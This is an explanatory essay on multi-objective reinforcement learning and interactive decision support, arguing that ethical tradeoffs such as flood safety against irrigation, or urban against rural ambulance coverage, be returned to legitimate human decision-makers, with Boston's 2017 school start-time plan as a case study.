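# Returning ethical tradeoffs to human decision-makers through interactive multi-objective decision support

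## What it means to return an ethical tradeoff to people

Interactive multi-objective decision support is a family of methods for building AI systems with several goals. The system works out which compromises between these goals are achievable, and people choose among them, either from a finished set or by answering questions while the system is still learning. More commonly, an engineer fixes the balance beforehand in a formula. When the goals are ethical, such as keeping people safe and treating them fairly, the engineer is making a moral choice for others, perhaps without realizing it.

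The operator of a dam at the outlet of a lake can hold water back through winter and spring so that farmers downstream have enough in the irrigation season, but a fuller lake is more likely to flood the people who live on its shore. No setting of the gates is best for both groups. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) describes how engineers usually build an AI controller for such a reservoir. They set a large penalty for a flood, a smaller penalty for each period in which the farmers go short of water, and a reward for the electricity the dam produces. They train the controller, look at what it does, and then adjust the numbers and retrain it until its behaviour seems acceptable. Those numbers imply how many dry fields one flooded house is worth. Nobody asked the farmers, the residents or the government that answers to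 both about that tradeoff, and it is hard to recover once the penalties and rewards are added into a single score.

The designer has to choose some of the numbers without any basis. In *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*, Mannion, Heintz and colleagues ask whether a self-driving car should lose 10, 100 or 1,000,000 points for hitting a piece of street furniture.

### Rewards, policies and value vectors

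Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program, called an agent, starts in some state (it is April and the lake is high) and takes an action (it opens the gates halfway). It then arrives in a new state and receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, it learns to collect as much reward as possible in the long run. Training produces a policy, a rule that determines what the system does in each situation.

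In the multi-objective version the reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective, and an objective is one thing on which the designers score the system separately. Adding up these lists over time, and averaging over whatever chance may bring, gives the policy's value vector:

V = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the lists of rewards at successive steps, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E stands for the average. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same formula, but with a single number for each r.

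Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer has found four policies for the dam and scored them on two objectives.

| Policy | Years without a flood | Irrigation demand met |
|---|---|---|
| Low lake | 99% | 70% |
| Middle lake | 97% | 85% |
| High lake | 92% | 95% |
| Late release | 91% | 80% |

Late release is dominated, meaning that another policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Here two other policies do better on both objectives, so nobody who cares only about floods and irrigation has a reason to want late release. Choosing among the remaining three policies is harder, because switching from any one to another improves one objective and worsens the other. These three make up the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

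A computer can find the frontier, but it cannot choose a point on it from the value vectors alone. For example, arithmetic does not rank 97 and 85 above or below 92 and 95. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) states formally that value vectors give only a partial ordering of policies, so identifying the best one requires further information about how to prioritise the objectives. Returning an ethical tradeoff to people means getting that information from them.

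### Turning the list into one number

A utility function is a formula that turns a value vector into one number expressing how good it is for a given person. The simplest kind multiplies each objective's result by a weight and adds up:

u(V) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂

The weights are positive and sum to 1. With equal weights, the high lake scores highest for the dam, with 93.5 points against 91 for the middle lake and 84.5 for the low one. The middle lake scores highest once the weight on flood safety passes two thirds, and the low lake does once it passes about 0.88. Doubling the safety weight from 0.3 to 0.6 would therefore not change the choice, but raising it from 0.65 to 0.70 would cut floods from eight years in a hundred to three and take away a tenth of the water the farmers require. Real systems have the same problem on a larger scale. Hayes and colleagues point out that doubling the reward for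 electricity need not double the electricity produced.

Weights are fine when the right person supplies them and they express what that person wants. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon imagine a passenger in a self-driving car who is short of money, in no hurry and has a bad back. The passenger gives speed a weight of 0.1, saving 0.5 and comfort 0.4. In front of a speed bump, braking scores −0.4, 0.4 and 2.1 on the three objectives, for a weighted total of 1. Accelerating scores 5, −0.2 and −1, for a total of 0, so the car brakes. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which might suit somebody late for a train, the car would accelerate, because accelerating would total 2.24 and braking 0.34.

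Some preferences do not fit a weighted sum. Deschamps and colleagues describe a delivery truck owner who has two large clients, A and B, and wants to deliver as much as possible without neglecting either. A suitable utility function is the smaller of the two clients' totals, u(V) = min(V_A, V_B). A truck that serves only A then scores zero, however many parcels it delivers, whereas a weighted sum would let a big enough gain for A make up for B getting nothing. Concerns about fairness often take this form.

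Suppose the truck alternates, serving only A one day and only B the next. Over a month the clients do equally well, but each day one of them gets nothing and may cancel the contract. Whoever chooses the utility function has to decide whether to apply it to the average over many runs or to each run separately. The two give the same result if the function is a weighted sum. Hayes and colleagues observe that a commuter with a lenient employer can rely on a good average arrival time, but one who pays a fine for each late arrival cannot, and a patient may have only one chance at a treatment.

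The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" implies that lists of rewards are unnecessary. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single reward, so a problem with many objectives can always be converted into a problem with one. Roijers and colleagues reply that the conversion takes two steps and that either can fail. Somebody has to write down the utility function, and engineers then have to restate the problem so that its rewards still add up over time. If the function is non-linear, the restated problem can be too large to solve. Writing down the function may also be too difficult. If a new railway line would spoil a beautiful view, planners could price the loss by the fall in nearby house values, but people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical tradeoffs like that than to choose between actual alternatives.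 Vamplew and Foale (2021) go further and propose rewards with several components as the better model of intelligence in general.

This dispute matters less to the question of who decides than either side's language suggests. Even if one number is always enough in principle, somebody must supply the function that produces it, and the reward hypothesis does not specify who.

### When preferences enter

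The decision-maker is the person or body with authority to choose the tradeoff. For the dam, this might be a local council. It need not be the engineer, the operator who uses the system, or the people the water reaches. The decision-maker's preferences can enter at three points, and how the work is divided between person and machine depends on which point is used.

In a priori methods, the decision-maker states preferences before learning begins. This is the easiest arrangement for the machine, which has to find only one policy for one utility function, but the hardest for the person. Geiger (2008), in *Proposition of the Interactive Pareto Iterated Local Search Procedure*, notes that the approach requires relatively detailed information about the decision-maker's preferences. *Demonstrating the Applicability of PAINT to Computationally Expensive Real-life Multiobjective Optimization* (2011)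 adds that people may struggle to define their preferences before seeing any feasible solution. The council would have to choose between 0.65 and 0.70 without knowing that the choice affected anything.

A posteriori methods reverse the order by computing the frontier, or a representative part of it, before the decision-maker chooses. The decision-maker doesn't have to express preferences as numbers and, as Geiger remarks, can get on with other tasks while the computer works. However, these methods require a great deal of computation, much of it on policies that this decision-maker would never consider, and the resulting set may be too large to look through.

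Interactive methods alternate between presenting one or a few candidate solutions to the decision-maker and using the reaction to steer the next stretch of the search. The system doesn't have to compute the whole frontier, and people can find out what is possible before they commit, but they have to be available throughout. Ceyhan (2026) adds in *ParetoChat* that the classical methods rely on stable answers in a set form, such as a target level for each objective, which suits specialists better than other people. Preference elicitation is the general name for asking people questions to estimate their utility function or find the policy they prefer.

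Real projects do not always fit under one of these headings, and Hayes and colleagues describe six scenarios. In the "known utility function" scenario, preferences are known from the start, as when a wind farm's operator knows how to rate power output against wear on the turbines, and one policy is enough. In the "unknown utility function" scenario, the utility function becomes known only after learning ends. Roijers and colleagues illustrate it with a transport network that balances journey times against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily. Planners compute a set of policies once, and each day's price determines which one is used. A market therefore sets the weight on pollution without anyone deliberating over it.

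In "decision support", people choose from the same kind of precomputed set and may never write down a formula. Hayes and colleagues put the reservoir in this category, since a council or government would decide collectively once it could see the options. In their "interactive decision support" scenario, a traveller can easily put a figure on cost and travel time but not on comfort or reliability, and ranks possible journeys while the system learns.

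The last two scenarios allow for changes of mind. With a "dynamic utility function", the system keeps a set of policies ready so that it can switch without performing poorly while it retrains. This could help when a new government has different priorities in military purchasing from the old one. Under "review and adjust", the decision-maker reviews the choice before anything runs and can revise it, or even the objectives. The example is a traffic system for part of a city, with pollution as a single objective. When a map of the results shows high levels around a school, pollution is split into two objectives, one for the whole area and one for sensitive places. The other five scenarios, as Hayes and colleagues describe them, take the list of objectives as given. That is a serious limitation for ethical choices, because people may notice that something is missing only when they see what a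 policy would do.

### Where the idea comes from

Interactive methods began in operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. *Linear programming with multiple objective functions* (Benayoun, de Montgolfier and colleagues, 1971) proposed giving up the word "optimum" for problems with several objectives and looking for a "best compromise" instead. In its procedure, STEM, the decision-maker sees a compromise and says which objectives could be relaxed, and the search is repeated within the narrower range. *An Interactive Approach for Multi-Criterion Optimization* (Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg, 1972) applied a different method to the running of an academic department, using the decision-maker's judgements about small, local tradeoffs to move towards better solutions. *An interactive programming method for solving the multiple criteria problem* (Zionts and Wallenius, 1976) assumed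 that a person has a utility function but cannot write it out, and inferred the weights from answers to simple questions.

Experiments with people followed almost at once. Wallenius (1975), in *Comparative Evaluation of Some Interactive Approaches to Multicriterion Optimization*, had business students and managers plan production, stock and labour for a fictitious company, and compared the first two of these methods with plain trial and error. Hwang, Paidy and colleagues (1980), in *Mathematical programming with multiple objectives*, classified about two dozen methods by when the decision-maker gives preference information: a priori, progressively (what others called interactive), a posteriori or never. The fourth class is missing from most later discussion, though a system whose engineer picks the weights without consulting anyone looks much the same as one in that class to the people it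 affects.

The 2013 survey by Roijers and colleagues extended these questions to reinforcement learning and automated planning, where a system makes a long series of connected decisions. It set out three of the six scenarios, and Hayes and colleagues later added the rest. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) connected this work to AI safety in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*. They examined ethical, legal and safety-based proposals for keeping AI beneficial and found that all of them require a system to consider several factors that may conflict. They argued that maximising a single expected utility supports such decisions badly, and proposed utilities with several components and non-linear rules for selecting actions. Their argument concerns what a system can represent, so finding out whether people choose well when given the choice requires a different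 kind of evidence.

Practice has moved more slowly than the argument. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) report in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that most work still handles only two to four objectives, whereas a system built on one well-known psychological theory of basic human values would need ten. The interface has changed, though. ParetoChat is a language-model assistant that turns a request in ordinary words into settings for an optimisation program, shows the result and takes feedback. Ceyhan applied it to past data on assigning couriers to orders at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, where it sometimes mistranslated what the user wanted. In the benchmark tests, another language model played the decision-maker, so those results give little evidence of how well ParetoChat would work with people.

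### The order of the work

The builders of such a system must first decide which choices to leave to people, and to which people. They then compute the frontier. It is usually too big to show in full, so someone reduces it to a menu, the options that the decision-maker actually sees. Both the selection of options and their layout can bias the choice. If preferences are to be elicited during training, someone must design the questions and allow for tired, hasty or contradictory answers. Some situations, such as an imminent car crash, leave no time for a question. For these, the decision-maker must leave a standing instruction, a choice made beforehand that the system applies automatically whenever the situation occurs. Once the policy is in operation, it affects real people, so someone must have recorded who chose it and why, and must answer for what it does.

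## Deciding which choices to return, and to whom

The argument against letting designers set ethical weights has three steps. Weights between ethical objectives express moral judgements. Designers have no special authority to make such judgements for other people. So the people who do have authority, or those who will live with the results, should make these judgements, knowing what is achievable. Each step needs some qualification.

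### Testing the argument

The first step holds for fewer numbers than one might expect. In the dam example, many changes to the safety weight don't change which policy is chosen, so nobody gains or loses by them. An engineer can also discard a dominated policy without asking anyone, provided the list of objectives is complete. The moral judgement lies in choosing among the policies on the frontier.

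People also make moral judgements before they set any weights, when they decide what to measure. Mannion and colleagues suggest that the software record only whether an event happened, as a 1 or a 0, and that a separate process settle how good or bad the event is. An engineer could then log collisions with street furniture without having to judge how bad they are. Somebody must still decide what counts as an event, and if the list omits near misses with cyclists, later votes cannot give them any weight.

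The second step applies where a system has power over people who haven't consented to it. Knowing how to train a dam's controller gives nobody the right to decide how many dry fields offset a flooded house. But designers can have ordinary kinds of authority in other cases. A client may delegate the decision to them, or customers may knowingly accept a product that affects only themselves. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, objects that the call for broad public participation in AI rests on weak grounds because it meets no demand for legitimation. That seems right for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it is less convincing for a dam, where the residents never agreed to anything and can't opt out of the flood. Technical writing often ignores this difference. Mannion and colleagues, for example, refer to the preferences of "the system designer or end user" as if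 the two were interchangeable.

The "or" in the third step obscures a dispute. People with authority and people who bear the consequences are often different people, and they may want different things, as they did in Boston in 2017.

### Boston's school start times

School districts save money by using the same bus for several schools, which means spreading start times across the morning. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) explain in *From School Buses to Start Times* that a district that wants to change those times has to estimate the effect on transport costs and reconcile it with several competing objectives. Boston had wanted to change its start times for decades but could not find an affordable way to do it. The three researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), won a public contest with an algorithm that could find one. According to INFORMS's *Optimized school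 bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, their tool could find and evaluate schedules on the "efficiency frontier" (the Pareto frontier) of several criteria drawn from community feedback.

The Boston School Committee approved a new schedule on 6 December 2017. According to officials' figures in *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), the schedule would cut the share of elementary pupils leaving school after 4 p.m. from 33 to 15 percent and raise the share of secondary pupils starting after 8 a.m. from 27 to over 94 percent. This would require 84 percent of the city's 125 public schools to change their times.

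The plan was also meant to be fairer. Ellen Goodman, a law professor, describes the analysis by race in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). Under the old schedule, white students were the only group whose most common start time was in the popular slot between 8 and 9 a.m., though only 39 percent of them started then. Under the new schedule, about 54 percent of students in each major racial and ethnic group would start then.

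Families then learned that some elementary schools would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30, and that parents with children of different ages faced as many as three bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition. On 22 December, just over two weeks after the vote, the superintendent dropped the plan. In a statement reproduced in Universal Hub's *BPS cancels start-time changes*, he maintained that the schedule would have met its goals but conceded "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

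The district reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff through 17 meetings and other outreach. But according to Goodman, it never effectively explained how the shifts would alter a family's day or let anyone try the model. In the Boston Teachers Union's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students*, parents and students working with a local campaign group said they were appalled by the lack of transparency. The School Committee had the formal authority to choose and was choosing from computed options, while families had been asked what they cared about in general and then given a result.

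Joi Ito, then at MIT, signed a newspaper article criticising the city. He later met the researchers, who showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of them white, in a school system where white families make up about 15 percent. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito concludes that people who understood what the algorithm was optimising would have agreed that the new schedule was better on the whole, though he doubts that privileged families would have given up good start times voluntarily.

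Two points count against his optimism. The NAACP, which campaigns for the rights of Black Americans, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice also opposed the plan, because poorer households were least able to rearrange their days. And The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) suggests that the algorithm, if anything, worsened the conflict by making the choices stark. This case can't settle the question, because the Globe's interactive model, which let readers adjust the tradeoffs themselves, came out nine months after the cancellation.

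The new schedule beat the old one on every objective that officials publicised, so the old one looked dominated. If we add another objective, the share of families who can keep their present routine, the old schedule returns to the frontier, because no other schedule can beat it on that objective. Goodman thinks that families who had worked with an early version of the model might have chosen stability over change, and that the result would have been less equity. The families saw this tradeoff only after the vote.

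### Objections to handing the choice over

Returning a choice to someone is an improvement only if that person has a better claim to it than the designer had. A passenger with a bad back may trade speed against comfort, because the discomfort is the passenger's own. But being offered a choice does not give the passenger authority over other people. If the same settings screen lets the passenger trade speed against the safety of pedestrians, the engineer has moved the decision from one person without authority to another.

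People with a good claim to make a decision may still choose unjustly. After the protest, Boston kept a timetable that gave white students more of the convenient start times. Himmelreich calls broad participation "morally myopic" and argues that it creates oversights by the public and moral problems of its own. Designers can also choose unjustly, and this is harder to notice when their choice is a number in the code. Constraints can rule out the worst outcomes beforehand. Within those limits, anyone who hands over a choice must accept that it may go the wrong way, because a company that overrides the decision-maker whenever it disagrees has kept the choice for itself.

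Experts are better placed to judge some of these questions. Sleep researchers know more than parents about how early school starts affect teenagers, and the Globe reported that few parents had thought about it before the district commissioned the algorithm. The researchers' knowledge belongs in the value vectors, as an estimate of how each schedule would affect students' health. But they can't determine from it how much an hour of sleep for one family's teenager is worth against another family's childcare. Someone who has watched the consequences of a tradeoff for twenty years may still weigh it more wisely, as well as predict those consequences better. This is a good reason for experts to advise the decision-maker, and sometimes to sit on the deciding body, but a weaker reason for software engineers to decide, since their expertise is in something else.

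Handing over a choice can also be a way to avoid responsibility for it. A firm that offers forty sliders, knowing that hardly anyone will move them, has in effect chosen the defaults while passing the blame to its users. In Boston, by contrast, officials had set the priorities, but much of the anger fell on the algorithm. The article Ito signed ran under a headline against blaming it for doing what officials had asked. The Regulatory Review describes "the machine says so" as a powerful source of legitimacy that can also be used to rebuff anyone who wants an explanation. Practical signs of a genuine transfer are that the decision-maker has time to consider the options and may reject all of them or ask for a missing objective. The designer is still accountable for which options were on the list.

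Himmelreich's remaining objections are that wide participation duplicates existing institutions, uses so many resources that it leads to injustice, and is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate it. The Boston case lends some support to the point about resources. The MIT team noticed that most critics at the crucial meeting came from wealthier parts of the city, and Ito suspects that families who were content with the new times paid less attention. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics in general in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They identify eight initially plausible arguments against democratising AI that they consider misconceptions, while granting that it may have drawbacks.

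The two sides disagree less on this question than their titles suggest. Himmelreich opposes having more people take part in more decisions, and would rather improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that already make them. Offering a council three policies for its dam, along with the floods and water shortages expected under each, fits his proposal well. His objections apply most strongly to asking every affected person about every system.

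### What should not be on the menu

Decision-makers should never be offered options that violate legal limits, individual rights or minimum protections, because they have no power to waive these on someone else's behalf. For example, a city may not shorten bus rides by leaving out pupils who use wheelchairs, even if most parents would vote for it. Boston's algorithm took account of wheelchair-accessible buses and of pupils who needed collecting from home.

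In a computed set of options, each of them becomes a constraint. Write Vᵢ(π) for the result that policy π achieves on objective i, and cᵢ for the minimum that the law or a right requires. The system keeps a policy only if

Vᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ for every protected objective i

and the decision-maker chooses among what is left. If the law required the dam to avoid floods in at least 95 percent of years, the high lake (92 percent) would go, and the council would choose between the low lake and the middle one.

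A heavy weight on safety can't replace a constraint, because a weighted sum lets one group's gain offset another's loss, as with the truck owner's two clients. At a safety weight of 0.68, the middle lake beats the high lake by 93.16 points to 92.96, so the high lake is rejected, as the limit requires. But if engineers improve the canals so that the high lake meets all of the farmers' demand instead of 95 percent, its score rises to 94.56 and it wins, even though it floods the shore as often as before and a constraint would still exclude it.

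Mannion and colleagues recommend "threshold lexicographic ordering" for keeping a system within acceptable safety bounds. The rule treats all policies that reach the safety threshold as equally safe and ranks them on the next objective. With a threshold of 95 percent, it would pick the middle lake because it delivers more water than the low lake, and the council would have nothing to decide. A builder who wants to return the choice to the council should use the threshold only to remove options that fall below it.

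Constraints of this kind can miss important differences when they are set on averages. Mannion and colleagues compare an action that always earns a reward of 1 with one that earns 0 or 2 with equal chance. Both average 1, so any minimum set on the average allows both or rules out both. Averaging across people causes a similar problem for rights, because individuals hold them. A policy that meets 85 percent of irrigation demand overall might leave the farms at the end of the canal with nothing. To guarantee each farm a minimum, the designers must score the worst-served farm separately and apply the limit to that score.

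Adding constraints also removes choice, sometimes all of it. If the farmers must get at least 75 percent of demand and the 95 percent flood rule still applies, the low lake fails too, and only the middle lake remains. If the flood rule is then tightened to 98 percent, no policy passes, and somebody has to relax a limit or pay for a better dam. Whoever sets the constraints may therefore have more influence than whoever chooses among the remaining policies, and people can rule out competing options before anyone weighs them by calling a preference a right. So the authority to set a constraint should come from a law, a court or a body with at least as strong a mandate as the decision-maker. Mannion and colleagues give changes in the law as another reason to keep a varied set of policies ready.

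Lesser protections are harder to classify. Ito reports that the Boston team could have added constraints to limit extreme cases, such as schools finishing at 1:30 p.m. Nobody has a right to a later finish, but a district might reasonably decide that no family should have to bear a change that large, whatever the total benefit, and accept a somewhat worse schedule for everyone else.

### Candidates for decision-maker

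| Decision-maker | Reason to let them choose | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| User | Knows their own circumstances and lives with the result | May shift costs onto bystanders |
| Operator | Knows the daily work and can act quickly | Has its own interest in cost and convenience |
| Professional committee | Understands the consequences and has time to study them | May share an outlook that the affected people do not |
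| Public body | Holds a legal mandate and answers to the public | May yield to whoever protests loudest |
| Affected people | Bear the consequences | Are hard to identify, and those with spare time speak most |

The same person can give different answers in different roles. Ito recalls a study in which people approved of a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passenger to save many pedestrians, but would never buy one. The car's design would therefore depend on whether people were asked as customers or as citizens. When a choice affects strangers, the citizen's answer should carry more weight, because the customer who pays for the car is only one of the people it affects.

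Research projects tend to collect preferences from whoever is available. Mannion and colleagues describe one that modelled the preferences of domain experts on a traffic problem with 11 objectives. They also describe MIT's Moral Machine, an online survey that collected tens of millions of answers about how driverless cars should behave in dilemmas. Neither the experts' knowledge nor the survey's size gave anyone a mandate to make decisions about a particular city's roads. Mannion and colleagues add that survey answers about designed scenarios may not carry over to the real world.

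It is often best to divide the decision. The general rule is to give each part of a tradeoff to the smallest body that includes, or answers to, everyone who stands to lose from it. For a self-driving car, a legislature could set the minimum protection for pedestrians, a regulator could limit how much the car may delay other traffic, and the passenger could choose between speed, cost and comfort within those limits. For the dam, the council would choose the policy, and the operator might schedule maintenance but would have no discretion over floods. Specialised fields have their own ways of combining decision-makers. In the United States, for example, a committee of clinicians, patients and others sets priorities for donor lungs.

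Applying that rule means deciding who stands to lose, which philosophers call the boundary problem. For the dam, the farmers and lakeside residents clearly count. Shoppers who pay more for vegetables after a dry summer have a weaker claim to be included, and children who will inherit the farms cannot attend the meeting. A public body avoids some of this difficulty because its membership doesn't depend on working out the consequences first. This is a practical reason to prefer an existing body that has jurisdiction, even if it wasn't designed for the purpose.

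### When the people choosing disagree

Even the right people will disagree, and Vamplew, Foale and colleagues discuss three responses. Designers can write a single utility function for everyone beforehand, but this is difficult, and the function may reflect the average preference and neglect minorities. They can compute the frontier and let the stakeholders consult or vote, but this takes time, and voting has known defects. For example, if three equal groups rank the options as A, B, C, as B, C, A and as C, A, B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so no option beats both of the others. Finally, designers can combine people's separate utilities with a formula chosen for fairness.

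Two such formulas give extra protection to people who do badly. The generalised Gini function sorts the stakeholders' utilities from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest. The Nash function multiplies the n utilities together and takes the nth root, so one very low score pulls the result down. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the two groups at the dam rate each policy out of 10 and the Gini function gives two thirds of the weight to the less happy group.

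| Policy | Residents | Farmers | Average | Gini | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low lake | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Middle lake | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| High lake | 3 | 10 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

The average favours the high lake, while both fairness formulas favour the middle one. If the farmers give their ratings out of 100, the Gini function switches to the high lake because their numbers are much larger than everyone else's. The Nash function still picks the middle lake, since multiplying one group's scores by ten raises every policy's total in the same proportion. But somebody has to choose the formula, which is another moral judgement about other people's interests and raises the same question of authority.

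*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that sorts people into groups with similar priorities and trains a policy for each group. People compare pairs of behaviours, saying which one better serves each value, such as safety or comfort, and which one they prefer overall. The algorithm uses the judgements about each value to learn a reward for that value, which all groups share, and the overall preferences to learn a set of weights for each group. It then assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their answers, adjusts the weights and rewards, and repeats. It trains the policies at the same time and has people compare the behaviour they produce, so that the comparisons stay close to what the system would do.

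Two measures guide the grouping. "Representativeness" is the average share of comparisons on which a group's weights agree with its members' own answers. "Conciseness" is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree, so it falls when the algorithm splits people into groups that hardly differ. Using more groups tends to raise representativeness but lower conciseness.

The researchers tested the method on simulated people in two artificial settings. In one, 15 simulated firefighters with five different sets of priorities weighed professional practice against saving lives by any means. The algorithm usually found four groups, whose weights matched about 97 percent of individual preferences, compared with 92 percent for an earlier method. In the other, 28 simulated agents with 14 sets of priorities wanted a car to balance reaching its destination, safety and comfort.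 The algorithm found four to six groups, whose weights matched about 91 percent of preferences. On average, only 47 percent of the firefighter groups' weights produced a policy exactly on the true frontier, although the rest came close. Sometimes two groups with different priorities got the same policy.

These results show that the algorithm can recover groups when they exist and when everyone's preferences take the form of a weighted sum. They don't show whether real people fall into such groups in matters like these. The method also assumes that people largely agree on what each value means and disagree only about its importance. In Boston, officials and civil rights organisations disagreed about what equity meant. Officials measured it by how evenly good start times were spread across racial groups, whereas the organisations asked which households could cope with the change. An algorithm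 that learned a single meaning of "equity" would have had to adopt one of these meanings or blend the two.

Giving each group its own policy solves the problem only when the groups don't have to share one outcome. Passengers can each have a car that drives as they like, within limits, but a lake has one water level, and Boston's schools shared one fleet of buses. In such cases, knowing that there are four groups doesn't determine which group gets its policy. The clustering also doesn't determine how much a group's size should count, or what to do about a person whose views fit none of the groups.

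A deeper objection applies to every method that starts from people's existing preferences. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* criticises the idea of an AI system that collects everyone's preferences and picks the option with the most support, arguing that democracy is not about aggregating preferences. On that view, citizens owe each other reasons and may change their minds when they hear them. Ito mentions deliberative polling, which allows for this by having a statistically representative group of residents debate a policy over several days. A sample of Boston families, including those with the most to lose and those too busy to protest, could have examined the possible schedules together. Because this asks so much of people's time, a city could do it for a school timetable but not for every setting in every system it runs.

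## Computing the options

A health authority that runs one ambulance service for a city and the surrounding countryside has to trade off the interests of urban and rural patients, because an ambulance stationed in a village cannot also wait in the city. Suppose its engineers have simulated six rules for stationing and dispatching ambulances, with the following invented results.

| Policy | Urban calls reached in time | Rural calls reached in time |
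|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% |
| B | 84% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 80% |
| D | 50% | 90% |
| E | 76% | 66% |
| F | 60% | 55% |

F is dominated because B, C and E all do better on both objectives. The other five policies form the frontier. In practice, engineers have to produce the list of policies by defining what counts as a good result and then searching an enormous number of possible rules. A mistake at either step can remove a policy before the authority knows it exists.

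### Turning objectives into rewards

For the ambulances, the simulator could give an urban reward of 1 when a vehicle reaches an urban call within the target time and 0 otherwise, and do the same for rural calls. Dividing the totals by the number of calls gives the percentages in the table. Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, built a larger example with traffic lights at a junction where four roads each have four incoming lanes. It has 16 objectives, one per lane, and each reward falls as the cars in that lane wait longer.

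The ambulance definition doesn't penalize further delay once an ambulance has missed its target time, so a patient who waits an hour counts the same as one whose ambulance is a minute late. The traffic-light definition has 16 objectives but none for pedestrians, so a policy isn't penalized however long they wait to cross.

Leaving out an objective can also eliminate a good policy. Suppose F is the only one of the six that gives crews a proper break in every shift. If the engineers score breaks as a third objective, F joins the frontier, as Boston's old timetable did once family routines were counted. If they don't, the software discards F, and the authority chooses among five policies that exhaust the crews, believing it has seen every option worth considering. A longer search won't help, because F would still lose on the two objectives the software scores.

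Bad measurement does similar damage. If the simulator underestimated speeds on country roads and put E's rural figure at 59 percent instead of 66, B would appear to dominate E. If it overestimated C's rural figure, and the truth was 65 percent rather than 80, C would stay on the frontier although E is better on both counts. (The section on lung allocation describes a real simulation error.)

Separate scores make some errors easier to trace. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that smashes a vase to avoid the family dog. With a single score, the robot could report only that swerving would have lowered its score by 3.451 points. With separate scores, its owner can see that swerving would have raised the risk of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner may think this estimate is wrong, which would mean correcting the value vector, or may accept it but think saving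 the vase was worth such a small risk, which would mean changing the utility function.

The choice of units also affects which option scores highest. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) point out in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that a reward on a much larger scale than the others may dominate the total even if its weight is small. Suppose the city makes 20 calls for every rural one. C scores highest when the engineers put equal weights on the percentages, but A scores highest when they put equal weights on the number of calls reached, and they may not realise that the second method favours the city.

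### What weighted sums miss

If the urban percentage has a weight of w and the rural percentage a weight of 1 − w, D has the highest total when w is below 0.33, C when it is between 0.33 and 0.59, B when it is between 0.59 and 0.77, and A when it is above 0.77. E never has the highest total, because it beats B only when w is below 0.43 and beats C only when w is above 0.70. On a graph of the two objectives, E lies in a dent in the frontier, below the straight line that joins B and C.

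A, B, C and D make up a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every choice of weights. A Pareto coverage set contains a policy for every value vector on the frontier, so it also includes E. Deschamps and colleagues explain that a Pareto coverage set has a best policy for any utility function that rises whenever an objective improves, whereas a convex coverage set guarantees this only for weighted sums. They add that some researchers use the two terms interchangeably even though their methods can find only the convex set. An authority that has paid for "the Pareto frontier" may therefore have received a set that leaves out E.

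The missing policy could be the one the authority needs. Suppose the authority wants to reach at least 75 percent of urban calls and 65 percent of rural ones. E meets both standards, but A and B fail the rural one and C and D fail the urban one, so anyone shown only those four would conclude that no policy meets both.

### Judging the average or each day

The authority could also meet the standard by alternating. If it uses B on three days out of seven and C on the other four, the average results are:

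urban: (3 × 84 + 4 × 70) / 7 = 76

rural: (3 × 60 + 4 × 80) / 7 ≈ 71.4

This matches E on urban calls and beats it by more than five points on rural ones. If only averages count and the authority is willing to alternate, E is dominated after all. The convex coverage set is then enough to build the whole frontier, which saves a lot of computing.

No single day looks like that average, however. On B days the service reaches only 60 percent of rural calls, and on C days only 70 percent of urban ones, so it breaks the standard every day of the week. As with the truck that alternated between two clients, the verdict depends on where the authority applies its utility function u. If R stands for the results of one run, here a day, the two choices are:

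judging the average: u(average of R)

judging each run: average of u(R)

The two formulas are called "scalarised expected returns" and "expected scalarised returns". Let u be 1 if the results meet both standards and 0 otherwise, and suppose for simplicity that every day matches its policy's percentages exactly. Alternating then scores 1 by the first formula and 0 by the second, while E scores 1 by both.

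It isn't obvious that the authority should judge each day separately. A villager can't choose the day of a heart attack, so their chance of a timely ambulance is 71.4 percent under alternation but only 66 percent under E. Urban patients have the same chance either way. Most patients would therefore have good reason to prefer alternation. Judging each day makes sense if a bad day does damage that a good day can't repair, for example if late arrivals overwhelm a small rural clinic. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) gives a clearer case. The operators of a hydroelectric dam don't want a policy that might drain the reservoir completely, even if the policy is optimal, because an empty reservoir would be a catastrophe for nearby towns.

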